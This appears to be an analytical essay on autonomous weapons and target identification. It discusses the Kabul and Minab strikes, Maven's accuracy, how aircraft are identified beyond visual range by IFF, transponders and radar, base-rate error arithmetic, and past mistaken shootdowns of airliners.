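Camouflage can indirectly endanger civilians. A developer at the Ukrainian company Aero Center told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024, for Maven, the American military's AI targeting system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer software is probably better. Missing a tank is a military loss and harms no civilian, but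 if designers respond by letting the machine attack on weaker evidence, such as a gun barrel under a net, it will misidentify more tractors and irrigation pipes as tanks.

An aircraft in flight cannot hide under a net or behind a wall. But stealth designs and jamming can conceal it from radar, and beyond visual range an autonomous system usually has no visual image to use instead.

### Kabul, August 2021

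On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

The crew acted after about eight hours of surveillance. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and there were intelligence reports that the next attack would involve a white Corolla. When one stopped at a building that analysts linked to the local branch of Islamic State, drones began following it. The watchers saw Ahmadi drive around the city, pick up colleagues and load heavy containers into the car. They concluded that the containers held explosives, but security-camera footage from his office later showed him filling them with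 water.

The military at first cited a second, larger explosion as proof that the car had held a bomb. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, who was in charge of American forces in the region, called the strike a mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed it and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, although Said thought the people watching could easily have missed the child at the time. He recommended that a separate team challenge the assumptions behind such a strike before anyone fires.

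Everyone involved correctly saw a white Corolla and a man loading containers into it. They were wrong about what the car was for, and eight more hours of watching might not have corrected the mistake, because the watchers fitted each new observation to the bomb they expected. Better object recognition would not have helped. A machine searching for a white Corolla that had visited a suspect building and been loaded with heavy containers would have found the same car.

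Software might have been better at spotting the child because it does not tire of scanning video, and an alert in those two minutes could have stopped the launch. This supports giving human crews such software, but it only weakly supports removing the crews, since somebody still had to ask whether the whole story about the car was true.

Air combat has few close equivalents to the Kabul case, because pilots rarely have to infer whether an aircraft is a weapon from where it goes. The exception is an airliner that hijackers may have seized. But pilots also rarely have eight hours to decide. In Kabul there was time for a second team to ask what else might be in the containers, whereas an unidentified aircraft may leave or fire within minutes.

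### Minab, February 2026

The most serious recent case on the ground was a strike on an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. At least two missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, has identified by name at least 157 people killed there, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

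The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible. The intended target was an Iranian base next door, which had once included the school building. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Pentagon had still not published its findings as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from officials speaking anonymously.

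An analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the note went unseen and the relevant computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence because they were rushing to provide targets. One official told him the failures went back years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the reported use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

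AI's role is less clear. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. People quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans and stale data. The article adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason for doubt. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets by itself. Even so, a program that draws up or ranks a list of targets influences which buildings people examine, and American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

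People approved the target at Minab, and the missiles flew to the coordinates they were given, so it was not an autonomous engagement. But an autonomous weapon relying on the same database would have made the same mistake. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies current practice can speed up such errors. Software could also help catch them. Since the strike, Central Command and its partners have changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases.

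A building can stop being a military target while its walls and coordinates stay the same, and years may pass before anyone updates the record. The number of people inside can change much faster. Teachers in Minab had begun sending children home because of the war, and many parents told reporters that they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. A fighter aircraft remains a fighter for its whole service life, but the label on its track may become wrong within seconds if it crosses another aircraft and the software confuses the two.

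### Wood's comparison with the bomb

Wood thinks critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that the law does not apply to other weapons. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a cleaner, yet forces may lawfully drop one. The duty to distinguish combatants from civilians falls on the people who attack, so he would ask whether they may use a given weapon in a given place, knowing how it tends to fail.

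Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work inside, and he assumes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building and might harm workers next door. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Since the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, Wood concludes that a commander who has both weapons must choose the drone.

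One objection is that the bomb kills cleaners because they are near the target, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and makes no decisions. On Wood's view, it carries out a process that the commander started, and the commander aimed both weapons at the same command centre.

But if the drone decides nothing, then its rule for selecting people is the commander's. A commander who knows about the mops has in effect ordered it to shoot anyone holding something with a long handle. An officer who gave human soldiers that order, in a building known to employ cleaners, would struggle to call the deaths incidental. Wood could answer that the order still kills fewer people than the bomb, which is true but shows only that the drone is the less harmful of two options.

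The case for autonomy is weaker still because the same drone could instead send its video to an operator who approves each shot and can tell a mop from a rifle. If the radio link works and there is time, the duty to minimise harm that rules out the bomb also seems to rule out the autonomous mode. Wood's argument for autonomy is therefore strongest where jamming or speed makes human approval impractical.

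The example also depends on a human having chosen the building. The treaty prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and nobody has chosen a specific target for a drone sent to search a whole district for armed men. Much the same is true of the wingman that patrols a block of sky. Wood accepts that an autonomous weapon without limits of time and area could be a grave danger, so he would presumably restrict both patrols. Like Zając's closed zone, his example weakens the claim that all such weapons are unlawful, but it gives little support for using a weapon when its users cannot predict what it will encounter.

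### Easy ground targets and hard aircraft

A column of tanks in an empty desert raises few of the problems described so far. Tanks are military by nature, there are no houses for the blast to destroy, and a drone can watch for hours to see whose side they are on. The crews may still have abandoned the tanks, and wounded men may be lying beside them. The crews may also be trying to surrender, but a camera can at least show a white flag.

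An air-defence radar that is transmitting may be easier still, because its frequency and pulse pattern often reveal the model and a missile can follow the signal to its source. Wood concedes that such missiles may home in on civilian radars. The crew can also switch the radar off, and the missile must then rely on a stored location or may go off course. In April 1999 a NATO missile of this type, fired at a Yugoslav radar, strayed into Bulgaria and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, without killing anyone. A weapon that ended its attack when it lost the signal would be easier to justify than one that searched for another radar.

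Wood also counts aircraft among the easy targets, arguing that military aircraft fly much faster than airliners and carry identification equipment. But fighters usually cruise at about the speed of an airliner to save fuel, and military transports are no faster. The identification equipment can confirm a friend but cannot prove that an aircraft is an enemy because it does not reply. An unknown aircraft near an air route might therefore be an airliner, and neither its speed nor its failure to reply would rule that out.

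The number of civilian lookalikes can matter more than the machine's accuracy. Suppose that a machine recognises 90 per cent of enemy tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of heavy civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 30 tanks and one bulldozer, it would attack about 27 tanks and have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the bulldozer. In a farming district with 30 tanks and 600 tractors, it would attack about 27 tanks and 6 tractors, so almost one in five of its attacks would be on a civilian vehicle.

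A machine with the same accuracy against aircraft, facing 20 enemy fighters near a route that carries 40 airliners, would attack 18 fighters and, on average, 0.4 airliners. Only about one attack in 46 would be wrong, far fewer than in the farming district. But with 150 people in each airliner, the expected number of civilian deaths would be 60, compared with 6 tractor drivers. The figures are invented, and real errors would cluster in particular conditions, but they show how a low error rate in the air can still mean more civilian deaths.

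### Does the domain itself matter?

Most of the supposed advantage of air combat comes from features that some ground targets share. This becomes clear when the other features are held steady and only the domain changes. A tank column in an empty desert and a group of enemy fighters in a sky with no other aircraft are about equally easy to judge. A van in a city and an unknown aircraft near an air route are both hard, though for different reasons. This supports Sparrow's list of restricted settings, which included both air and ground targets.

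Some differences are inherent to air and ground. Nobody lives in the sky, so an air-to-air strike endangers no nearby residents except those under the wreckage. Airliners also follow planned routes and broadcast their identity, unlike drivers and pedestrians. Other differences favour the ground. Soldiers can stop a truck at a checkpoint or wait for it to park, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and mistakenly shooting down an airliner can kill several hundred people. A rule based only on "air" and "ground" would miss most of these differences, so it would make more sense to set permissions by type of target and surroundings.

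| Domain | Target | What the attacker must know | Who else is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Fighter in a sky empty of civil traffic | That it is hostile, not friendly or neutral | Friendly crews; people under the wreckage |
| Air | Unknown aircraft near an air route | Whether it is an airliner, a friend or an enemy | Up to several hundred passengers |
| Air | Military transport | That it is hostile; whether it carries wounded people or evacuees | Protected people aboard; people below |
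| Air | One-way attack drone | That it is hostile and has nobody aboard | People below; friendly aircraft nearby |
| Air | Light aircraft or hobby drone | What its user is doing with it now | Anyone aboard; people below |
| Ground | Tank column in empty desert | That it is hostile; whether the crews have surrendered or left | Wounded soldiers nearby; friendly or neutral troops |
| Ground | Transmitting air-defence radar | That the signal is military; where the radar is if it goes silent | Staff of civilian radars; people living nearby |
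| Ground | Tank in a village | The same as in the desert, and who is in the houses | Residents |
| Ground | Truck or van | What it is carrying at the moment, and for whom | Driver, passengers and passers-by |
| Ground | Building | Its present use and who is inside at that hour | Occupants and neighbours |
| Ground | Person on foot | Whether the person is fighting, surrendering or wounded | Civilians mistaken for fighters; bystanders |

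## How an aircraft is identified beyond visual range

Radar can show roughly how fast and how high an aircraft 80 kilometres away is flying, but a crew or a computer has to infer whose it is from other evidence. Some of that evidence can prove that the aircraft is friendly, and some can make it very likely that it is civil. Hardly any shows directly that it is hostile, so the crew or computer often labels an aircraft hostile because the other possibilities look unlikely.

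### Questions by radio

In identification friend or foe (IFF), one aircraft sends a coded question to another. The second aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers automatically, works out the reply from a secret key. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, because an enemy without the key should not be able to produce one.

An aircraft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile. A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or switched off, its crew may have loaded the wrong key, a wing may block the antenna during a turn, or the aircraft may belong to an ally with incompatible equipment. An airliner has no key either, so this test alone cannot distinguish it from an enemy bomber. Sending the query is also risky in war, since the enemy may detect the transmission and locate the sender.

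An airliner's transponder replies to a simpler, unencrypted radio query, giving air traffic control a four-digit code and the aircraft's height. Most airliners also broadcast their position and a permanent aircraft address, which anyone can receive. An air-defence centre can compare this information with the flight plan, which sets out the intended route and times. When the code, position and plan all agree, the track is very probably the airliner it appears to be.

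The comparison can misidentify both civil and military aircraft. An airliner may have a faulty transponder, divert around a storm or leave four hours late, and its flight plan may never have reached the military unit that needs it. Satellite navigation jamming can also make it broadcast the wrong position. Civil signals don't prove who is sending them, and military transports routinely use civil codes on ordinary flights.

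Even so, the civil transponder gives air combat an advantage over ground attack. Airliners already broadcast who they are, and nobody could equip every truck and pedestrian in a war zone to do the same. A designer could program an uncrewed wingman never to attack a track with a plausible civil signal, which would protect most airliners. But an enemy aircraft could avoid attack by sending a false civil signal, and a commander who had lost a tanker to such an aircraft would want to switch the rule off.

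### What silence can prove

Such a rule does not protect an aircraft that sends no signal. Its electrical system may have failed, or its crew may miss every call because they are listening on another frequency. Many gliders, light aircraft and balloons have no transponder. In wartime, friendly combat aircraft, like enemy ones, normally turn off their transmitters to avoid detection.

The chance that a silent aircraft is an intruder depends on the traffic. Suppose that one civil flight in 200 goes silent and that intruders are always silent. On a day with 1,000 civil flights and one intruder, about six aircraft will be silent, and five of them will be civil. In a zone with ten intruders and no civil flights, every silent aircraft is military, though some may be friendly. A machine ordered to attack any aircraft that does not answer would therefore depend on someone's estimate of civil traffic.

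### Radio and radar emissions

Non-cooperative target recognition means working out an aircraft's type from its radar, radio or infrared signature, without any reply from it. One method is to detect the target's own transmissions. A receiver on the fighter measures the frequency, pulse length, pulse spacing and scanning pattern of any radar it picks up, and software looks for the nearest match in a library of radar types. The crew then infers the type of aircraft from the type of radar. This can help them recognise an airliner, because airliners carry weather radars of a kind that fighters do not.

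The method fails if the target transmits nothing. A fighter crew can leave its radar off and rely on data from another aircraft. Several air forces may have bought the same radar, so a match may not show which of them is operating the aircraft. A modern radar can also change its pulses through software, so they no longer match the library.

Software could also recognise an enemy radar correctly but attach its signal to the wrong aircraft's track. A single receiver measures a signal's direction imprecisely, and its distance much less precisely still. At 80 kilometres, a three-degree error in direction amounts to about four kilometres sideways, so the software could attach the radar's signal to the track of a nearby airliner.

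### Engines, range profiles and images

The radar echo contains information about how the target is built. Moving parts slightly shift the echo's frequency, and *Deep Learning on Multi Sensor Data for Counter UAV Applications*, a review of drone detection methods, lists jet turbines, rotor blades and birds' wings among the parts that do this. On a jet, the radar usually detects the fan or compressor blades at the front. Their number and speed produce a pattern that can reveal the type of engine.

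This requires a radar view into the air intake that lasts long enough to measure the pattern. Many stealthy aircraft have curved intakes that hide the engine blades. Identifying the engine may not be enough to identify the aircraft, since versions of the CFM56 power both Boeing 737 airliners and American KC-135 tankers. False signals may also cause misidentification. *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* cites a finding that even modest artificial changes to the echoes from drone rotor blades can fool trained classifiers.

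A range profile measures the target's structure along a single line. The radar sends a signal that covers a wide band of frequencies, which lets it separate the echoes of parts at slightly different distances. The result is a row of numbers, one for each thin slice of distance, with peaks where the nose, the engine intakes or the tail reflect strongly. Each slice is *c*/2*B* thick, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 400 megahertz, which is common in published experiments, a slice is about 37 centimetres thick, so a 60-metre airliner viewed end-on fills about 160 slices.

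López-Rodríguez, Escot-Bocanegra and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition*, explain why these profiles are hard to use. When two parts of the aircraft lie in the same slice, their echoes may add up or cancel out, and a slight movement can change which of these happens. With the radar in their experiment, a turn of more than 0.3 degrees could move parts of the longest aircraft into different slices. A library therefore needs profiles of each aircraft from many angles and with the various pods and missiles it may carry.

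A radar image adds a second dimension to a range profile. As an aircraft turns, its parts move towards or away from the radar at different speeds, and a computer can use the differences to build a rough picture. López-Rodríguez and colleagues note that reliable range profiles are much easier to obtain than images and quicker to process. A target flying straight at the radar turns very little relative to it, so the image may be poorest when a pilot most needs it. Infrared cameras can help at shorter distances, but cloud blocks them.

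### How well recognition works in tests

Published accuracy figures can be high. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Guided Dual-Branch Fusion Model for High-Resolution Range Profile Target Recognition*, measured range profiles of ten types of airliner, from the small CRJ-900 to the Boeing 747. They trained their software on 3,000 profiles of each type and tested it on another 1,000. The software identified the right type in 93.59 per cent of cases.

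With noise as strong as the signal, the software's accuracy fell to 51.58 per cent. A simpler version, without the part that looks for the main peaks, had scored 91.73 per cent on clean data but scored 19.95 per cent in the same noise. Guessing would have scored 10 per cent. The results on clean data were therefore almost no guide to how much the two versions would differ in poor conditions, such as when a distant target returns a weak echo.

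The test was also easy because all the aircraft flew the same fixed route, so the training and test data showed them from nearly the same angles. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method needs trials under broader and more realistic conditions before anyone deploys it.

An air force also cannot expect its enemies to let it measure their aircraft for a radar library, so López-Rodríguez and colleagues built theirs from computer simulations. They then compared the library with real radar measurements of five airliners, cut into 175 short sequences. Their best method identified 144 of these correctly, or 82.3 per cent. It identified 92.9 per cent of the Boeing 747 sequences but only 72.1 per cent of those from the Fokker 100, its worst result. In an earlier experiment they cite, software using a simulated library recognised 98 per cent of simulated profiles but only 70 per cent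 of real ones.

Fighters are scarce in the measured radar data. *Radar HRRP Target Recognition Based on Stacked Autoencoder and Extreme Learning Machine* (2018) used 26,000 profiles each of an Antonov propeller transport, a Yak-42 airliner and a Cessna Citation business jet. *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025) also used measured data from an Antonov, a Yak-42 and a Citation, but its data for the F-15 and F-18 was simulated. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) used simulated data for six military types, including the F-22 and the Russian Tu-160 bomber, and measured data for five civil types.

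A commander needs to know how often software mistakes a real airliner for an enemy combat aircraft, and none of these figures measures that. The rate could be lower than the published error rates suggest, because most of the tests require the software to identify the exact model, and confusing two Airbuses would not matter if both were civil. A fighter is 15 to 20 metres long and an Airbus A320 almost 38, so length alone should distinguish them in many cases, though it would not distinguish a fighter from a small business jet.

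The percentages also cannot be ranked against one another. *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive* notes that headline accuracies for small drones do not necessarily measure the same problem when they come from different sensors and sets of target types. The same caution surely applies to aircraft.

### Types missing from the library

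The simplest recognition software always picks the closest match in its library. If the library contains ten aircraft types and the sensor detects an eleventh, the software will label it as one of the ten, possibly with high confidence. The unlisted type could be a new enemy drone or a rare civil aircraft that nobody thought to include.

Newer software can also label a target "unknown", an ability engineers call open-set recognition. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a paper on recognising radar targets under jamming, cites several such methods for range profiles.

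Designers of such software have to choose how unfamiliar a target must look before the software rejects it. A strict setting rejects many aircraft of known types, while a loose one misidentifies some unfamiliar aircraft as known types.

*Teaching large language models to see in radar* tries to reduce the need for data by recognising an aircraft type from one to 20 examples. This would help with a new fighter that a radar had observed a few times, but there would still be no examples of an aircraft that nobody had measured or simulated.

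A cautious designer would make the wingman hold its fire whenever the answer was "unknown". This would protect unusual civil aircraft, but it would also spare any enemy type that is new to the library. An enemy could exploit that by introducing a new model or changing the shape of an old one, and the pressure to attack unknown aircraft would grow during the war.

### The same type on both sides

Even perfectly identifying an aircraft's type does not establish its nationality, because different countries fly the same types. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, and Greece and Turkey both fly the F-16. Russia and Ukraine also share several models of tank, but soldiers can paint large letters on a tank that are visible on camera, whereas radar cannot detect an aircraft's markings. To tell a Greek F-16 from a Turkish one, a crew needs an IFF reply, a report of where each one took off, or some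 difference in equipment.

Military aircraft built on airliner bodies are even harder to identify, because their size, speed and engines are much the same as those of the airliners they are based on. The E-7A, the radar aircraft from which an operator approved the Ghost Bat's shot in the Australian test, and the P-8 patrol aircraft are both modified Boeing 737s. The EP-3E, an American surveillance aircraft among the simulated types in *Teaching large language models to see in radar*, was developed from the Lockheed Electra, a 1950s airliner.

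In the work by Xia and colleagues, the software mistook an Airbus A330-300 for an A330-200 in 16.5 per cent of cases, and an older type of neural network did so in 31.2 per cent. The A330-300 is longer and would fill about 13 more slices of a range profile if the radar saw it end-on, but the software still confused the two. Even if the software had been right every time, a commander would have learned only that the aircraft was an A330-200, which airlines fly with passengers and several air forces fly as a tanker.

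An antenna on the roof, a powerful radar or hours of flying in circles may distinguish the military version of an airliner from the civilian one. A tanker flying to its refuelling area may show none of these signs. Fighters depend on such aircraft for fuel and information, so an enemy has a strong reason to attack them from as far away as possible. Some of the most valuable targets in the air are therefore among the easiest to confuse with airliners, and a long-range shot leaves the least opportunity to look more closely.

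### Movement and shared reports

Tracking a target already provides its speed, height and route. These can rule out an airliner more reliably than they can confirm one. A target at Mach 1.5 is not an airliner, and one that has followed an air route at 11,000 metres for an hour probably is. Between these extremes the evidence is weak, since fighters usually cruise at about an airliner's speed. An airliner in trouble may also descend steeply, leave its route or turn back towards a city, any of which could look like an attack.

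Other aircraft and ground radars can supply information that a fighter's own sensors lack. The fighter may receive a track over a data link, along with the label someone else has given it. Several radars can also observe the target from different angles. *Spatio-Temporal-Frequency Graph Attention Convolutional Network for Aircraft Recognition* (2022) proposes combining different radars to recognize aircraft, partly because recognition from a single radar deteriorates when the signal is weak. The best evidence of nationality is often a continuous track that begins at a known airfield.

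Sharing labels can also spread a mistake. If one radar crew labels a track hostile and three aircraft receive the label, its repetition may look to a fourth like agreement among independent sources. When a track breaks off and a new one starts nearby, software may also wrongly treat the two as one aircraft and pass a hostile label to an airliner.

### The unidentified objects of February 2023

In February 2023, American fighters shot down three objects over North America that nobody had identified. On 4 February, a fighter had destroyed a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina that had crossed the continent. Fighters then shot down the first unidentified object off northern Alaska on 10 February, the second over the Yukon on 11 February and the third over Lake Huron on 12 February (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025, *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects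 over North America*). None of the three had transmitted its position or communicated with air traffic control.

A transcript of the Department of Defense's *Off-Camera, On-The-Record Briefing* (2023) shows that, on the evening of the last shootdown, officials knew from intelligence that the first balloon came from China but did not know the origin of the other three objects. General Glen VanHerck, who led NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, would not call those three balloons because he could not say how they stayed up.

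In the Lake Huron case, several means of identification failed. On 11 February, NORAD picked up a radar contact in Canada about 70 miles north of the American border. F-15s reached the area shortly before dark. The area had no data link through which ground radars could direct the fighters' sensors, and the pilots found nothing. The radar operators then lost the track, and the civil aviation authority had never picked it up. Hours later, an intermittent contact appeared farther east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but could not confirm it.

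Part of the sudden increase in unknown objects came from a change in radar settings. Radars normally filter out very slow echoes to remove clutter. NORAD had loosened these filters after the Chinese balloon, so its operators began to see small, slow objects that may always have been there. VanHerck added that in earlier years fighters had gone up to investigate tracks that turned out to be birds or weather, or that nobody ever explained.

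Even at close range, pilots could not immediately identify the object over Lake Huron. *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s* (Trevithick, 2026) describes cockpit recordings in which a pilot would not really call it a balloon, followed by a decision to call it one after all. Infrared video that the Pentagon released in May 2026 shows something round with a line hanging from it. A Canadian air force report suggests that the Lake Huron object was a weather balloon from Michigan and that the Yukon object may have been a radio hobbyist's balloon. Sean Kirkpatrick, who used to run the Pentagon office that studies unexplained sightings, has said that all three objects were balloons.

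Nobody had mistaken the objects for bombers, however. VanHerck could have ordered an attack on his own authority if they had committed a hostile act, such as firing a missile, or shown hostile intent, such as manoeuvring into a position to attack. He saw neither, so the decision went to the political leaders, who chose to destroy the objects because they might endanger airliners or pass over sensitive sites. The day before the Alaska shootdown, F-35s had gone up to check whether anyone was aboard.

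The case shows how much depends on the rules a machine follows. One that could attack only after a hostile act or clear hostile intent would have left all three objects alone, while one that treated silence and the lack of a flight plan as proof of hostility would have attacked all three, and probably many others. Glesby and Lackenbauer quote a Chinese diplomat who, citing the World Meteorological Organization, put the number of weather balloons in the sky each day at nearly 1,000. The case reveals little about how often software would confuse fighters with airliners, because small balloons differ so much from both.

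### How rare errors add up

As in the earlier example of tanks and tractors, the mix of traffic matters even for a very accurate classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that software labels 95 per cent of hostile aircraft as hostile, and also 2 per cent of civil ones. Let *H* be the number of hostile tracks and *C* the number of civil tracks. The share of "hostile" labels that fall on civil aircraft is then

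0.02*C* / (0.02*C* + 0.95*H*).

The table applies this to two airspaces with 20 tracks each. It assumes that the machine attacks every aircraft it labels hostile, that every missile hits and that each civil aircraft carries 150 people.

| | 18 hostile, 2 civil | 4 hostile, 16 civil |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft labelled hostile | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Civil aircraft labelled hostile | 0.04 | 0.32 |
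| Civil share of "hostile" labels | about 0.2% | about 7.8% |
| Expected deaths aboard civil aircraft | 6 | 48 |

The software performs equally well in both columns. In the second, more than nine in ten of its "hostile" labels are correct, but if each enemy aircraft has a single pilot, acting on those labels would kill an average of about 13 civilians for every enemy. Most such engagements would harm no civilian, but about 28 per cent would shoot down at least one airliner.

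The software would have to mislabel fewer than one civil aircraft in 2,400 to bring the expected deaths in the second sky below one. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 7,200 independent trials with civil aircraft, without an error. Thousands of profiles from a few flights would not count as that many independent trials, because they come from the same aircraft in the same conditions.

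Requiring a second source of evidence can greatly reduce civilian deaths. Suppose the machine attacks only if a second test also identifies the aircraft as hostile, and that this test flags 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and 5 per cent of civil ones. If the two tests fail independently, both will misidentify a civil aircraft in 1 in 1,000 cases. Expected civilian deaths in the second sky fall from 48 to 2.4, and the machine still attacks more than 85 per cent of enemy aircraft.

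But failures often have a common cause. An electrical fault may disable an airliner's transponder and radio at once, and heavy jamming may corrupt the range profile while it blocks the data link. In the worst case, every airliner that fails the first test also fails the second, so the expected number of deaths is still 48. A machine that counts each missing signal as separate evidence of hostility would overestimate the probability that an aircraft is hostile when the failures share a cause.

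The same arithmetic applies to human crews, who work from the same sensors. A machine could in principle handle it better by requiring stronger evidence near an air route than in an empty sky, but it would need an accurate figure for the local civil traffic. If its operators entered two civil aircraft (the first column) when there were 16 (the second), it would accept weaker evidence than it should.

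The best-known tests of AI in air combat did not measure any of this. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, software beat a human pilot in simulated F-16 dogfights. According to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions*, the simulator gave the software perfect knowledge of its opponent's position throughout. The software therefore never had to find the other aircraft or work out whose it was.

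Aviation Week also watched Anduril demonstrate four small jets in Texas. An operator added a simulated Chinese J-35 fighter to the picture the jets shared, sent one of them to intercept it and approved the simulated shot. The jets had neither the sensors nor the computing power to perceive their surroundings, so the simulated data supplied the intruder's identity. A newer American research programme, AI Reinforcements, moves from one-on-one dogfights to battles beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. Its testers would also have to include many airliners, some of which do not respond, to measure the most important error, which is mistaking an airliner for an enemy aircraft.

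## Airliners shot down by mistake

Software tests provide little evidence about mistaken attacks on airliners, but people's past mistakes are on record. In six well-documented cases since 1973, people in armed forces decided to fire on passenger flights and shot them down, killing 1,179 people. Fighters fired in the two oldest cases, a warship in 1988, and land-based launchers in the three most recent.

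### Two airliners intercepted by fighters

On 21 February 1973 Libyan Arab Airlines 114, a Boeing 727 bound for Cairo, got lost and flew over Israeli-occupied Sinai. Two Israeli F-4 Phantoms flew close enough to see the men in the cockpit and signalled them to land. Israeli commanders feared a spy flight or a suicide attack, and the fighter pilots reported that they could see no passengers because the window blinds were down. When the airliner turned back towards Egypt, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, approved an attack. After an interception of roughly ten minutes, the Phantoms hit the airliner with cannon fire at short range. It crashed while trying to land in the desert, and 108 of the 113 people aboard died.

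Accounts differ on whether the Libyan crew understood the order to land. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, attributed the flight's position to a navigation error, and its council condemned the attack. Israel called the attack an error of judgement and paid compensation. The Israelis knew the aircraft was an airliner but misjudged what it was there to do, much as the drone crew in Kabul misjudged the white Corolla.

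Korean Air Lines 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, drifted more than 500 kilometres off course on 1 September 1983 and crossed Soviet territory twice. ICAO reopened its investigation after Russia handed over the flight recorders, and concluded in 1993 that the crew had probably left the autopilot on a constant compass heading. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying near Kamchatka that night, and Soviet commanders assumed the intruder was another RC-135. They had about two hours to identify it before they had it shot down, but there were gaps in the radar track.

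The pilot of a Soviet Su-15, Gennady Osipovich, saw the airliner's lights and fired his cannon as a warning, but he had no tracer rounds to make the shots visible. He then launched two missiles from a few kilometres away, and all 269 people aboard died. Years later he said he had seen two rows of windows and known the plane was a civil type, but that anyone could convert such a plane to military use. He did not tell his controllers what he saw, and they did not ask. ICAO found that the Soviet command had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the aircraft.

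### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Civil and military aircraft shared that airport, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there about a week earlier. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) presents the findings of the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments by his superiors. His team had the tapes from Aegis, the system that connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles, so they could compare the recorded data with the crew's memories almost second by second.

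The ship's radar detected the airliner 87 kilometres away, just after take-off. Standing orders required crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The airliner's transponder kept sending a civil code until the missiles hit.

About three minutes into the flight, the same sailor saw a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but for almost 90 seconds his IFF equipment kept interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas instead of following the airliner. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and weather that carried radio signals unusually far helped it reach the ship. Aegis never attached this code to the airliner's track. The sailor still announced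 an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen the officers were watching.

The ship's officers told their headquarters that they would fire at 37 kilometres unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard. At 37 kilometres Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter.

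The crew sent nine warnings, five of them on a military frequency that airliners do not use. The four on the international distress frequency gave the airliner's position, course and speed but not its transponder code, so its pilots might not have known the messages were for them. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to that frequency, because they were busy with the climb and with air traffic control. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had followed another American warship's instruction to turn and nearly hit a second airliner.

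When the aircraft was less than 30 kilometres away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, but the tapes show a continuous climb. Three others on watch also thought it was descending, though perhaps not independently.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 28 km | about 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 22 km | 12,370 feet | A report that it had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
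| 19 km, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The right-hand column comes from later testimony, which may have its own errors. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a time when, according to the tapes, the missiles had already hit and the airliner was falling.

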